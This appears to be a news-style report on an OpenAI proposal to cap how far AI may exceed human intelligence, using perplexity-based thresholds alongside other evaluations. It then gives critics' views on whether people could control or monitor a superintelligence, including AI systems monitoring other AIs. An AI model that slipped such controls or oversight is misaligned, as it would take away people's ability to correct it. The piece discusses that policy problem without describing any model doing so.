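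On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, arguing that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits would apply even to perfectly aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people intend. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each new threshold, and the limits could rise as people became more confident in the safeguards.

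OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next, and there are *N* of them, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Perplexity is precisely defined, but it misses much of what determines a system's abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, and two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Contamination could also distort perplexity. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside it, and much of the assessment would have to depend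 on them.

Critics doubt that any current plan would keep people in control of a superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes trustworthy AI systems can monitor the others and stay ahead of them, but thinks developers will fail at this on their present course. Mowshowitz also opposes handing control to AI, but argues that opposing it is not a plan, and that every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable once a superintelligence exists. He concludes that the only good way to avoid a handover is not to build a superintelligence.

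The physicist Anthony Aguirre had reached a similar conclusion in *Keep the Future Human*. In its March 2025 version, he argues against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but he would still allow powerful AI tools that lack at least one of the three.
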